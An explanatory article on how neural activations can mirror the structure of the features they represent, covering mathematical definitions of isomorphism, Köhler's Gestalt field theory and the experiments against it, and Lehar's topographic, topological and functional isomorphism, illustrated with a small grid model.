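# Topographic, topological and functional isomorphism between neural activations and the features they represent

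## Features, activations and maps that preserve structure

An isomorphism between neural activations and features is a one-to-one match between the internal states of a biological or artificial network and the things they represent, in which relations among the things correspond to relations among the states. Gestalt psychologists introduced the idea in the early twentieth century as a claim about brains and conscious experience. Researchers now also use it in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of trained neural networks. They find, for instance, that a language model's internal states for the seven weekdays lie in calendar order around a circle, and they then have to decide how to interpret the match.

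The vision theorist Steven Lehar (2003) distinguished matches in physical layout (topographic), in neighbourhood relations (topological) and in behaviour under transformation (functional). He argued that only the functional kind is strictly necessary. Judging that argument requires some neural network vocabulary and a little mathematics.

### Units, layers and activation space

An artificial neural network consists of units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input.

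A layer of d units therefore yields d numbers, which together form the activation vector h = (h₁, …, h_d). Activation space has one axis per unit, so every possible state of the layer is a point in it. For two units, the space is a plane. For a layer of a large language model, it has thousands of dimensions, but the same formulas for distance and angle apply.

A direction in this space is a vector v of d numbers whose length is 1. The dot product v·h = v₁h₁ + … + v_dh_d measures how far a state h extends along v. Each axis is a direction that puts all its weight on one unit. But the direction (0.6, 0.8) in a two-unit layer draws on both units, and in a large layer nearly all directions draw on nearly all units.

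Directions matter because a single unit often doesn't represent a single concept. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a clean case, in which a unit would have a large activation whenever the word is "blue" and almost none otherwise, and changing its value would shift the output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Often, though, one unit responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human reader, which is called polysemanticity.

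### Features and feature families

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" sometimes for an internal component of a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal component the vehicle and the property its content. Even researchers who mean the vehicle use the word for different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions, the entries of a dictionary learned by an auxiliary network, and the nodes of a circuit. Barez and colleagues use the word for a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it.

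A feature here means a property of the input or the world, such as a colour, a position or a month, that a network is said to represent. Activations carry the feature. We use separate terms because using one word for both would obscure which two things are being matched.

Many features come in families whose members are related to one another. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between any two, so its definition describes a feature family. A property that is only present or absent is the limiting case with one value. Distance in a hierarchy is measured along the branches of a tree, and distance between hues is measured around a circle.

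The twelve months, numbered from 0 for January to 11 for December, are a convenient example. The distance between months x and y is the smaller of |x − y| and 12 − |x − y|, which adapts the formula Modell and colleagues give for the 365 dates of the year. December and January are therefore 1 apart, and January and July are 6 apart. The months also have an operation, moving forward by k months, which takes x to x + k and subtracts 12 whenever the sum exceeds 11. For example, five months after October is March, because 9 + 5 − 12 = 2.

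### Localised and distributed representations

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the classic definitions of local and distributed representations in *Distributed Representations*. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps represent many entities.

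In a distributed representation, each feature spreads across many neurons and each neuron serves several features. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) includes both conditions, but people tend to forget the second. If fifty units represented a month and nothing else, the representation would be redundant, not distributed. "Localised" is slightly looser than "local", since it also covers a small identifiable set of units.

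Whether a representation is local or distributed can also depend on scale. Hinton and colleagues described their scheme as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They saw no conflict between distributed representations and the evidence that different brain regions do different jobs, because the patterns they had in mind occur within such regions.

### Homomorphism and isomorphism

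A relational structure is a set together with some relations among its members. The months with the relation "is next to" form one, and the months with "has more days than" form another. Vernazzani, in *Psychoneural Isomorphism*, a philosophical study of the claim that mind and brain share a form, takes the formal definitions from a standard algebra text. Let A be a structure with relations Rᵢ and B a structure with relations Sᵢ of the same types. A homomorphism is a function m from A to B such that, for every i,

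if ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ ∈ Rᵢ, then ⟨m(a₁), …, m(aₙ)⟩ ∈ Sᵢ.

A map from A to B is a homomorphism if, whenever some members of A stand in a relation, their images in B stand in the corresponding relation. A homomorphism can lose most of the detail in A. For example, suppose B has just two members, "odd" and "even", that count as neighbours, and we map January to odd, February to even, and so on. Neighbouring months always map to neighbouring labels, including December and January, so the map is a homomorphism, even though it gives March and November the same label.

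An isomorphism is stricter. The function must be one-one (no two members of A share an image) and onto (every member of B is an image), and "if … then" becomes "if and only if". Vernazzani makes that last change himself, because the text he quotes has only the one-way condition. The change matters because a function can be one-one and onto and meet the one-way condition without preserving the structure of A. For example, if twelve points all count as next to one another, the months can be paired with them in any order. The 12 pairs of neighbouring months then map to neighbouring points, as the one-way condition requires, but so do the other 54 pairs, so the ring structure of the months is lost.

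Some structures have operations as well as relations. For these, *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the algebraic version of isomorphism, a one-to-one and onto function f with f(x ∗ y) = f(x) ⊗ f(y), where ∗ is the operation on one side and ⊗ is its counterpart on the other. Combining two elements and then mapping the result must give the same answer as mapping each element and then combining them.

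Isaac's main warning is that isomorphism stays underspecified until someone stipulates which structure the map has to preserve. For example, the whole numbers and the fractions are isomorphic as bare sets, because they can be paired off one to one, but not as ordered sets, because there is always another fraction between two fractions and no whole number between 2 and 3. Hinton and colleagues wrote that in a local representation the structure of the physical network "mirrors the structure of the knowledge", but assigning one unit to each month guarantees only that the twelve units and the twelve months match as bare sets, not that the units reproduce the order of the year.

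Vernazzani adds that an isomorphism holds between mathematical models of things, and that the choice of model depends on what one wants to know. For example, a coffee mug and a doughnut have different shapes in ordinary geometry but the same shape in topology.

### Preserving distance, preserving continuity

Two special cases come up often in work on activation space. An isometry preserves distances, so d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair of points. Researchers usually allow a common scale factor, because the units of activation are arbitrary. A homeomorphism can change distances, but it must be one-to-one and onto, and both f and its inverse must be continuous. Stretching a circle into a long thin loop is a homeomorphism but not an isometry. Bending a line segment, minus one of its endpoints, into a circle is neither. The bending is continuous, but its inverse has to cut the circle somewhere,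 which sends nearby points on either side of the cut to opposite ends of the segment.

Testing for an isometry requires first choosing how to measure distance. Suppose the months lie at equal intervals around a perfect circle in activation space. Measured along the circle, January is six times as far from July as from February, as in the calendar, but in a straight line it is only about 3.9 times as far. The months therefore pass the test only if distance is measured along the circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along the curve matched a model's behaviour on weekdays and months better than straight-line distances did.

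Homeomorphism is too weak a standard for the months if they are strictly twelve separate values. Continuity places no constraint on a map between finite sets of isolated points, so any reordering of the months counts as a homeomorphism. Modell and colleagues note that, in their theory, a family of m discrete values becomes m points. For a topological standard to require a ring, one must specify which months are adjacent or treat them as samples from a continuous year. However, a network need not represent anything meaningful between the months. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday circle in language models behaves more like seven discrete states than a continuous loop.

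### Three carriers of structure

When someone says that a network has the structure of the year inside it, at least three different things in the network could have that structure.

One structure that a map can preserve is the spatial arrangement of the units. Neurons in a brain have physical locations and neighbors, but the order of units within a hidden layer of an ordinary artificial network is arbitrary. The next layer sums the contributions from each unit, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains, one can therefore shuffle the units along with their weights without changing the function the network computes. Position matters only in networks designed to use it. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026),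 for example, each unit has a fixed coordinate on a two-dimensional sheet, and training pushes nearby units to respond alike.

Structure can also lie in the arrangement of points in activation space, which does not depend on where the neurons are. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) explains why. If two neurons exchanged their tuning curves (the record of how strongly each responds to each stimulus), the distances among the network's states would stay the same. More generally, rotating the whole set of points preserves its geometry, so the same geometry, such as a ring representing the months, is compatible with a few selective neurons or with information spread over many.

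Then there are the operations that turn one state into another, which is to say the computation itself.

Each can match the year while the other two do not, and small invented networks are enough to show it.

Suppose twelve units are arranged in a physical ring, one per month in calendar order, and exactly one is active at a time. The units for December and January are adjacent, but in activation space every month is the same distance, √2, from every other, so no month is closer to its calendar neighbours than to the rest. If the network's only task is to output the number of days in the month, it also contains no operation that steps from one month to the next.

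Now take two adjacent units and give month x the activations cos(30x°) and sin(30x°). The twelve states are equally spaced around a circle in the plane. But two units cannot be laid out in a ring of twelve, and if the network again only prints the number of days in the month, no operation moves the state around the circle.

As an example of the last case, four units could encode each month's number in binary, from 0000 for January to 1011 for December, and a later layer could add one, returning to 0000 after December. Applying this step k times always gives the month k later, so the operation matches the calendar exactly. However, the distances between states don't match the distances between months. August (0111) and September (1000) differ in all four units, which is as far apart as two states can be, while January and September differ in only one. The physical layout of the units, a row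 of four, doesn't resemble a year either.

The months are localised in the first of these networks and distributed in the other two, but this difference is incidental. The localised network would also have the operation if it had an added layer that shifted activity from each of the twelve units to the next. It is also plausible for a network's geometry not to match the operation it performs. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that language models tend to give cyclic time a circular geometry. Yet according to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, and only later converts 14 into February.

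### What the structure may match

It is equally important to specify what the neural activity is supposed to match. Vernazzani cites earlier writers who allowed for an isomorphism between the brain and the environment, between the brain and experience, or among all three, and others who also treated the stimulus as distinct.

For a language model, the stimulus is a written word. March and May share their first two letters, although April comes between them, and nothing in the spelling puts December next to January. The ring comes from the order in which the months follow one another. A network whose states grouped March with May and left April elsewhere might match the spelling of the months fairly well but their order badly.

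Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that structural similarity alone does not determine what an internal state represents. For example, a ring of twelve points matches the months of the year, but it matches the hours on a clock face or the semitones of an octave just as well. Even if we know that the points stand for months, 24 different assignments preserve the relation "is next to": twelve rotations and the mirror image of each. If the relation is "comes right after", only the twelve rotations preserve it. Something other than the ring's shape must therefore determine which point represents January. Landau and Keren look for it in the state's function, including how the rest of the system uses the state.

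The structure of an experience is harder to determine than that of the stimulus or the world. Anyone can write down the words or the calendar without a theory of the mind, but the structure of an experience, such as picturing the year as a wheel, has to come from the person who has it. Vernazzani notes that naive introspective reports are unreliable. The Gestalt psychologists nonetheless began with experience.

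## Köhler's claim that brain and experience share a structure

They began with experience because they could observe it. Early in the twentieth century nobody could record much from a working human brain, but if experience and brain share a structure, a careful description of one also partly describes the other. The hope of learning about one from the other goes back to Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of psychophysics, which measures how sensations depend on physical stimuli. As Vernazzani recounts, Fechner asserted in his dissertation that soul and body run strictly in parallel, so anyone who properly understood one could construct the other. He later came to see them as two aspects of a single substance. Many of his successors wanted a more exact account of the relation. The physicist Ernst Mach proposed in 1865 that identical mental events must correspond to identical physical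 events, and by 1906 he was looking for a "similarity of form" between the two.

Georg Elias Müller published five axioms in 1896 to replace Fechner's parallelism. Luccio (2011), in *The Legacy of Gestalt Psychology*, singles out the second: every equality, similarity or difference between sensations corresponds to one between the underlying brain processes, and vice versa. If orange looks more like red than like blue, then the process for orange must be more like the process for red than like the process for blue. The axiom only requires these relations to match, so a process doesn't have to resemble the sensation it underlies. Lehar (2003), in *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience*, later drew on Müller for the principle that an experience can't contain more information than the brain state behind it.

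### From apparent motion to a general principle

Max Wertheimer's work on apparent motion, published in 1912, suggested a closer match. He showed observers, chiefly Wolfgang Köhler and Kurt Koffka, two lines in different places, one after the other. With a gap of about 200 milliseconds, the observers saw one line and then the other. With a gap below about 30 milliseconds, they saw both at once. At about 60 milliseconds, they saw a single line move across, although nothing in the apparatus had moved. Under some conditions, they saw motion between the two places without seeing any object move.

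Wertheimer explained the motion as a "physiological short-circuit". He supposed that excitation at one point in the brain affects a definite area around it. If a second point becomes active just as this disturbance peaks, excitation flows from the first point to the second, and the order of the two flashes determines the direction of the flow. Something in the brain would then travel in the direction corresponding to the seen motion, so the motion would have a counterpart of the same form. Müller's axiom required only that similar motions have similar processes, whatever form those processes took.

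Koffka counted a 1911 conversation with Wertheimer among the crucial moments of his life. *Isomorphism in Gestalt Theory* (Luchins and Luchins, 1999) quotes his account of the idea, which was that psychologists should stop thinking of brain processes as sums of tiny separate events and consider their large-scale properties, which would be the same as those of conscious experience. Wertheimer seems to have cared less about the physiology. In a 1937–38 seminar he distinguished Köhler's isomorphism, which concerned the brain, from his own, which concerned how behaviour is and how it appears. Abraham Luchins, who attended, recalled that Wertheimer did not think the short-circuit essential to understanding apparent motion.

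Köhler turned the idea into a general principle about the brain. In *Gestalt psychology* (1929), he claimed that the spatial order people experience is "a true representation" of an order in the underlying physiological processes. He made the same claim about order in time, and added that whatever people experience as one thing corresponds to a dynamic unit in the brain. Later writers usually quote a slightly different sentence: "Experienced order in space is always structurally identical with a functional order" among the underlying brain processes. Vernazzani dates it to 1929, but the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002) cites it from the 1947 edition.

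Suppose someone sees three dots in a row, A, B and C. The corresponding brain processes have a functional order that matches the dots if B's process lies between the other two in how they interact, so that A's process can influence C's only through B's. The processes need not form a row of excited spots on the cortex, as they would in a literal copy. Folding or stretching that piece of cortex would not change their functional order.

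Köhler's examples from 1938 fit the reading. He pointed out that the visual field is continuous and separate figures stand out within it, and he expected large-scale cortical processes to have both traits. He denied that molecular events in the brain look much like experience, and he did not require every element of experience to have a counterpart in the brain. Luchins and Luchins note that Gestalt isomorphism requires similar structures but not a one-to-one correspondence of elements, which makes it looser than a mathematical isomorphism.

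### The electrical field

Köhler had worked out the physics in a 1920 book, written while he was stranded on Tenerife by the First World War. He wanted to show that organised wholes exist outside the mind. For example, adding electric charge to one part of a conductor changes the distribution everywhere, so no part of the pattern is independent of the rest. Luccio lists four properties that Köhler found in both the brain's fields and the field of experience. Each field acts as a unit, but it can have articulated parts. Influence within it weakens with distance, so remote regions are nearly independent, and it contains bounded regions that stand out against a ground.

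Köhler proposed that electric currents spread through the visual cortex as they would through a conducting fluid, without keeping to the paths of the nerve fibres. He thought the shape of this flow was the structure that the brain shares with experience.

Proposing currents as the brain process made isomorphism testable. The principle alone doesn't specify a brain process, so no recording could contradict it. Currents, however, can alter the tissue they pass through, electrodes can detect them, and metal or an insulator in their way should disturb them.

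Köhler looked first for the changes in tissue. If a current alters the conductivity of the cortex, then staring at one figure for a long time should distort the next figure processed in the same region. He and Hans Wallach found that prolonged inspection of a pattern did shift the apparent shape and position of figures shown afterwards, and they called these distortions figural after-effects. The effects also occurred in depth and in other senses. They were a real discovery, but according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, it is far from clear that Köhler's hypothesis explains them best. Any mechanism that fatigues or adapts with use could produce an after-effect of some kind.

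Köhler and Richard Held then tried to record the currents themselves. In 1949 they placed electrodes on the scalps of waking people, over the visual area at the back of the head, and controlled for eye movements. As an object moved back and forth in view, the direction of the current changed with it. Köhler and other colleagues later recorded similar currents over the human auditory cortex and, more directly, in the cortex of cats.

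These results established that slow currents accompany perception, but not that perception depends on them. If moving an object shifts activity from one group of neurons to another, the electrical field outside the neurons will shift too, as a by-product. Also, a current that reverses when an object reverses matches only the object's direction of motion, whereas Köhler's hypothesis required the flow of current to match the layout of the whole visual field.

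### Gold, tantalum and mica

Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tested the claim more directly by disturbing the currents. In 1951 they laid strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one monkey and pushed gold pins into the cortex of another. Gold conducts far better than brain tissue, so nearby currents should have flowed through the metal and lost their normal pattern. The monkeys could still tell apart shapes they had learned before the operation.

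In 1955, Roger Sperry, Nancy Miner and Ronald Myers made many fine cuts through the visual cortex of cats and implanted tantalum wires, which conduct electricity. In a companion study, Sperry and Miner inserted plates of mica, which is an insulator. These cats, too, could still tell similar shapes apart.

The two laboratories had little else in common. Sperry believed that the specific connections of individual neurons matter, but Lashley doubted it. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, Lashley speculated that slicing off the cortex, turning it through 180 degrees and letting the fibres reconnect at random would disturb behaviour very little. So a shared commitment to nerve circuits can't explain the negative results.

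Köhler published a reply in 1958. Luccio considers its objections serious and reports that nobody answered them. He thinks that psychologists accepted the experiments as decisive after a very superficial look, and that this ended the field theory.

The gold foil may have diverted less current than its conductivity suggests. Ions carry current in tissue and electrons carry it in metal, so a weak steady current tends to build up charge where the foil meets the tissue, and this charge opposes further flow. Mica avoids this problem because it is an insulator, which obstructs current without any exchange of charge. But current can flow around a mica plate that doesn't divide the tissue completely.

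The behavioural measure also had limits. Picking the correct shape shows that a cat can still distinguish the two, but both might look somewhat warped to it. This objection is weaker because the animals had learned the shapes before surgery and could still recognise them afterwards, whatever had happened to their percepts.

Köhler's own work on after-effects would also have made it awkward for him to reply that the operations merely stretched the field while preserving which regions adjoin which. He had used small changes in current flow to explain small shifts in apparent position, so he needed the flow to represent distance as well as adjacency. If the slight changes left by a few minutes of staring can visibly displace a figure, wire or mica placed throughout the cortex ought to have a considerably larger effect.

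On balance, the experiments are strong evidence against the claim that recognising shapes depends on an undisturbed flow of current through the visual cortex. They do not refute isomorphism itself, because Köhler claimed both that experience shares its structure with some brain process and that this process is an electrical field. One can give up the second claim and keep the first, but the first then becomes untestable again until someone proposes another process.

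### Structural or functional?

Readers still disagree about how much similarity Köhler claimed between brain and experience. Lehar takes Gestalt isomorphism to be only functional, meaning that the brain must behave as if it had the spatial form of the perceived scene, whether or not it has that form. Luccio describes Köhler's principle as a "structural correspondence" between physiological events and the field of experience. Luccio (2010), in *Anent isomorphism and its ambiguities*, lists the contrast between structural and functional isomorphism as one of five ambiguities and blames them partly on the obscurity of the Gestalt writings.

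Köhler can be quoted in support of both a structural and a functional reading. The structural reading can cite his 1929 line that consciousness is akin to its brain processes "in essential structural properties", which Koffka took to be the general principle. The functional reading can cite his 1938 warning that isomorphism "is a relation between visual experience and dynamic realities". In the famous sentence that contains both words, "structurally identical" describes the relation between experience and brain, while "functional" describes what is on the brain's side of that relation, an order among interacting processes. As late as 1960 he still wrote of brain processes with a "functional structure", which would be a contradiction if the two words named rival kinds of isomorphism.

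Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the word "structural". Lehar uses it to mean a literal match in physical layout, and he is right that Köhler never claimed one. Köhler plainly did claim a match in organisation, which is what Luccio means by the word.

Two older interpreters called Köhler's isomorphism topological. The historian Edwin Boring distinguished it from topographic isomorphism, writing, "Shapes are not preserved, but orders are." Solomon Asch, a Gestalt psychologist, said that it preserves symmetry, closedness and adjacency, but not exact sizes and angles. The term captures Köhler's indifference to literal shape, but it is too weak to guarantee the relations in the examples. Stretching one wing of a butterfly keeps its topology but destroys its symmetry. Warping a sheet of rubber can push the middle one of three dots out of line, so it doesn't always preserve even betweenness,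 Boring's favourite relation.

Köhler never gave a definition that would settle the matter, and he doesn't seem to have minded. In the collection that Luccio edited, the psychologist Raymond Pavloski quotes Köhler's presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Köhler observed there that physicists had for decades been unable to distinguish energy sharply from force. They clarified the concept of energy by working with it, and he thought psychologists should do the same.

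Köhler's reasons for wanting isomorphism clarify what he meant by it better than his vocabulary does. He hoped it would support the view that mind and brain are one. In a 1960 passage quoted by Vernazzani, he wrote that if brain processes with one functional structure gave rise to psychological facts with a different structure, the mental world would be a realm with properties of its own, and "this would mean dualism". Behaving as if the structures matched would therefore not have been enough for him. A computer, for example, could store a visual scene in scattered memory cells and update every cell correctly whenever an object moved. It would behave exactly as if it contained the scene. But cells that stand for neighbouring points would never act on each other directly, because every change would go through a central processor, so the order of the computer's interactions would be nothing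 like the order of the scene. This computer would meet Lehar's functional standard but not Köhler's.

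## Lehar's three kinds of isomorphism

Lehar explains his terms with the example of seeing a block resting on a surface. He describes several physical models of this visual experience and decides which are isomorphic with it, and in what sense. The models have to match the percept of the block rather than the physical block, because Lehar holds that the world we see is an internal copy of the real one.

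### Flattening and warping

Lehar starts with a painted cardboard model containing a solid block, coloured surfaces and the empty space around them, all in the proportions of the percept. A voxel image would also work. Voxels are three-dimensional pixels, each holding the value for one small volume, and they need only be as small as the smallest feature a person can see. Lehar calls both models structurally or topographically isomorphic with the percept. The voxel model presumably qualifies only if the voxels are physically stacked in three dimensions, like coloured glass cubes, rather than stored in a file on an ordinary computer, which doesn't have that shape.

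A small grid makes it easier to follow what distortion does to these models. Take a vertical slice through the scene and divide it into nine positions:

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
7 8 9
```

The rows are heights and the columns are depths, with the viewer on the left. The model has nine storage elements in the same arrangement, 1 cm apart. An element is on if something fills its position and off otherwise. A block two units tall and close to the viewer therefore turns on elements 4 and 7.

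Lehar's next model compresses depth, like a bas-relief. In the grid, this halves the distance between columns to 0.5 cm. He still counts the model as isomorphic, provided that its scale shrinks too, so that 0.5 cm represents the depth that 1 cm did before. He draws the scale as gridlines, and the block spans as many of them as it did in the cardboard model. But the physical proportions are wrong, so he calls the match topological.

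He then bends the flattened model into waves, like the folds of the cerebral cortex. Raising the middle column of the grid by 0.4 cm has a similar effect. He calls this match topological as well. He points out that the perceiver would not notice the bending, because the lines that define straightness bend along with everything else.

| | Faithful | Flattened | Warped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 1 to 2 | 1 cm | 0.5 cm | 0.64 cm |
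| Distance from 1 to 4 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| Distance from 1 to 5 | 1.41 cm | 1.12 cm | 0.78 cm |
| 2 lies on the straight line from 1 to 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Neighbouring pairs still joined by a gridline | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Flattening the model already changes the distances between elements. Warping it also changes their ranking, so that element 1 is closer to element 5, its diagonal neighbour, than to element 4, directly below it. Only the connections along the gridlines stay the same after both changes.

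Lehar writes that the flattened model preserves "neighborhood relations, as well as betweenness". This is true because squeezing a picture in one direction keeps straight lines straight. But a topological match alone doesn't guarantee betweenness. In the warped model, for example, element 2 is off the line from 1 to 3.

2 still comes between 1 and 3 along the bent gridline, as Lehar could reply, but the gridlines preserve more than topology. Anyone who can count them can recover every distance in the scene, such as two steps from 1 to 3 and one step from 1 to 4. The warped model matches the scene completely when measured in gridlines, although it matches only the neighbour relations when measured with a ruler. "Topological" therefore describes the physical medium, not how much information someone could read from it. A real piece of cortex has no gridlines drawn on it, so something in how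 the system operates has to treat unequal physical steps as equal steps through the scene.

### A few planes of depth

The model that Lehar rejects divides the scene into a few depth planes, which separate only foreground from background. We can do the same in the grid by keeping the nearest column as the foreground and merging the other two into a background. Positions 2 and 3 then share an element, as do 5 and 6, and 8 and 9. A block at middle depth and a block at the back produce the same state, so the map is no longer one-to-one and can't be an isomorphism of any kind. It is still a homomorphism for the relation "at least as deep as", because if one position is at least as deep as another, its plane is too. But merging the columns reduces nine elements to six, which cuts the number of possible on-off patterns from 2⁹ = 512 to 2⁶ = 64.

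Lehar objects to such a model because people see a specific depth at every point of a surface and also see the empty space around objects as a continuous volume. Lehar's earlier article, *Gestalt Isomorphism and the Quantification of Spatial Perception* (1999), made a similar objection to more refined theories, including David Marr's "2½-D sketch", a flat map that records how the visible surface is oriented at each point. Maps of this kind have trouble with transparency. Suppose a pane of glass is at position 4 and a wall is behind it at position 6. A map with one entry for each height can record the glass or the wall, but not both. In the nine-element grid, elements 4 and 6 are on, and element 5 is off, which represents the air between the glass and the wall.

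The boundary between the flattened model and the depth-plane model is less sharp than it looks in the drawings. Lehar concedes that in any real medium a flattened model would store depth at a lower resolution, because the medium can hold only so much information per unit of distance. If each storage element in the grid were 0.75 cm wide, a slice 1.5 cm deep would hold two columns instead of three, and the flattened model would become the depth-plane model.

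Whether a representation is isomorphic with experience depends on how finely the perceiver sees depth. Lehar notes that someone whose brain used a flattened representation would find differences in depth harder to tell apart than differences in height or width, but would not see a flattened world. By the same reasoning, two depth planes would be isomorphic with the experience of an animal that saw only two depths. Lehar's verdict on the depth-plane model therefore depends on the claim that human experience of depth is richer than that.

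### Scrambled voxels

Lehar writes that a functional isomorphism "must also preserve the functional transformations observed in perception", such as motion. When a person sees a coloured surface move across the visual field, the stored colour values have to move together through the representation. He imagines an image stored across separate memory chips on a circuit board. When the moving pattern reaches the edge of one chip, it has to jump to the right place on the next without a break, because the viewer sees no break.

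Lehar then supposes that the model of the block has extra hardware that can rotate, shift and rescale the stored image on demand. The warped model could have such hardware too, if the hardware compensated for the warping. A model cut into pieces could also have it, if wires joined the pieces correctly. In the most extreme case, he scatters the individual voxels at random but preserves the functional connections between them.

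The grid can undergo the same treatment. Label the nine physical slots A to I and assign the scene positions to them as follows:

```
Slots     Scene position stored in each slot
A B C     2 7 5
D E F     6 1 9
G H I     8 3 4
```

Slot E, in the middle of the board, now represents the top near corner of the scene, and slot A represents the position just behind it. The scene has twelve pairs of neighbouring positions, and none of these pairs are in neighbouring slots. Someone who looked at the board without knowing the assignment could not see the scene's layout in it.

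We can now add wires that push an object one step away from the viewer. In the scene, the push moves the contents of position 1 to 2 and of 2 to 3, and likewise for the two lower rows. So on the board, the wires must run from E to A to H, from I to C to D, and from B to G to F. All the slots pass on their contents at the same moment. The slots for the nearest column, E, I and B, become empty, and whatever was in the farthest column leaves the scene.

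Lehar says that such a representation is functionally isomorphic with the percept, but not topographically or topologically isomorphic with it. He considers only the functional match strictly required. An orderly layout is, in his view, a matter of efficiency. In the grid, for example, the six wires have a total length of 6 cm when the elements are in their original places, and about 12.4 cm when they are scrambled. The extra length would grow quickly on a larger board.

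### Shifting before or after encoding

Lehar doesn't give a formula, but his requirement has a standard mathematical form. Let x be a scene and f(x) the state that encodes it. Let T be a transformation of the scene, and S the operation that the system performs on its own states. The system matches the transformation if, for every scene x,

f(T(x)) = S(f(x)).

On the left, the scene changes and the system then encodes the result. On the right, the system encodes the original scene and then operates on the code. Mathematicians say that encoding and transformation commute when both sequences produce the same state. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, includes the same requirement in one of its definitions of isomorphism. This requirement is Isaac's algebraic condition applied to an operation with one input instead of two.

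The scrambled board encodes a block at positions 4 and 7 by turning on slots I and B. On the left-hand side of the equation, the block moves one step back, to positions 5 and 8, and the board encodes the new scene by turning on C and G. On the right-hand side, the wires act on the original code, moving the contents of I to C and those of B to G, so C and G are on again. Activity on the board has jumped from the bottom right corner to the top right and from the top middle to the bottom left, while the block in the scene has slid smoothly backwards.

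The equation fails if the operation ignores the scrambling. Suppose the hardware moved everything one slot to the right. The contents of B would move to C, but the contents of I would be lost because I is at the right edge of the board. Only C would be on, and since C stands for position 5, the lower half of the block would be missing.

The shift moves each position's contents independently of the others, so if the wiring is right for each of the nine positions, it is right for all 512 scenes. Sequences of movements don't need separate tests either. If T₁ matches S₁ and T₂ matches S₂, then f(T₂(T₁(x))) = S₂(f(T₁(x))) = S₂(S₁(f(x))), so the combined movement also matches.

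But a representation that matches for one kind of movement may not match for another. A quarter turn of the slice moves position 1 to 3 and position 2 to 6. No series of shifts can do this, so the board needs more wires for it. Lehar writes that the exact requirements "depend on the functionality in question", so a claim that a representation is functionally isomorphic is incomplete unless it names the transformations.

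He also says that the added hardware would make the representation "invariant to rotation, translation, and scale". In the usual mathematical sense, an invariant code stays the same when the object moves, so that f(T(x)) = f(x). The board's code changes from I and B to C and G, so it is equivariant, meaning that it changes in step with the object. The hardware could still help to produce invariance, for instance by moving every block to a standard position before another part of the system tried to recognise it. He probably had this in mind, but it requires an extra step.

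The equation also doesn't require the representation to be volumetric, which Lehar wants. He stresses that even the scrambled model has an explicit value for every point in the perceived space. Very different codes can satisfy f(T(x)) = S(f(x)), including the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Sliding the image sideways does not change each wave's strength, but shifts its phase by an amount that depends on the wave's frequency and the distance moved. Rotating or rescaling the image also has an exact counterpart in the transform. A machine that stored Fourier transforms and had the right hardware would therefore satisfy the equation for all three of Lehar's transformations.

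The psychologist Roger Shepard offered the Fourier transform as an example of how a brain state might relate to an object. Lehar rejected the example, arguing that if the brain used such a code, the world would look like a Fourier transform, which is absurd. His functional isomorphism must therefore require both that the operations match the transformations and that each point of the percept has its own value in the representation. He bases the second condition on what experience is like, so someone who cares only about what a system can do has no obvious reason to accept it.

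### Layout without operation

Lehar's wording can suggest that the three kinds of isomorphism are ranked by strictness, with topographic the strictest and functional the least strict. He says that Gestalt theory requires "merely a functional isomorphism", as if anything that met the stricter standards would also meet this one.

The cardboard model has exactly the right layout, and therefore the right neighbour relations, but it is not functionally isomorphic to the percept. When the block in the percept slides backwards, the cardboard block stays where it is until somebody pushes it, and that person, not the model, supplies the operation S. Functional isomorphism requires less of a representation's layout than the other two kinds do, but more of its behaviour.

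A topographic isomorphism is always topological too, because a faithful layout preserves neighbour relations. Functional isomorphism, which requires working operations, is independent of both. The faithful, warped and scrambled versions of the grid can each have the shifting wires or lack them. Without its wires, the scrambled board is like a photograph cut into squares and shuffled. Someone with the key could reassemble it, but nothing in the squares corresponds to movement in the picture.

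Lehar blurs the distinction between topological and functional isomorphism at the end of his discussion. He says that terms such as "spatial representation" will from then on refer to "a functionally isomorphic model of space like the warped model". Earlier he had said that the warped model was functionally isomorphic only if it had hardware to perform the transformations correctly. Without that hardware, it is only topologically isomorphic. Read charitably, he takes the hardware for granted in the later passage. Read literally, the passage would make any static map with the right neighbour relations functionally isomorphic.

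The slip matters because critics doubted that his own theory contained enough movement. Rosenthal and Visetti (2003), in *Gestalt Bubble and the genesis of space*, a commentary published with his article, described his model of visual space as a static structure, a "diorama". In their view, a theory of perceived space should explain how it develops through an organism's own movements and across several senses. A diorama is much like the cardboard model, so if they were right, the theory would fall short of a standard he considers essential. The criticism is too harsh on his definitions, which do call for rotation, translation and scaling. But the definitions only add the hardware for these operations to a finished spatial image, without explaining how that hardware works or where it comes from.

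### The same words in other fields

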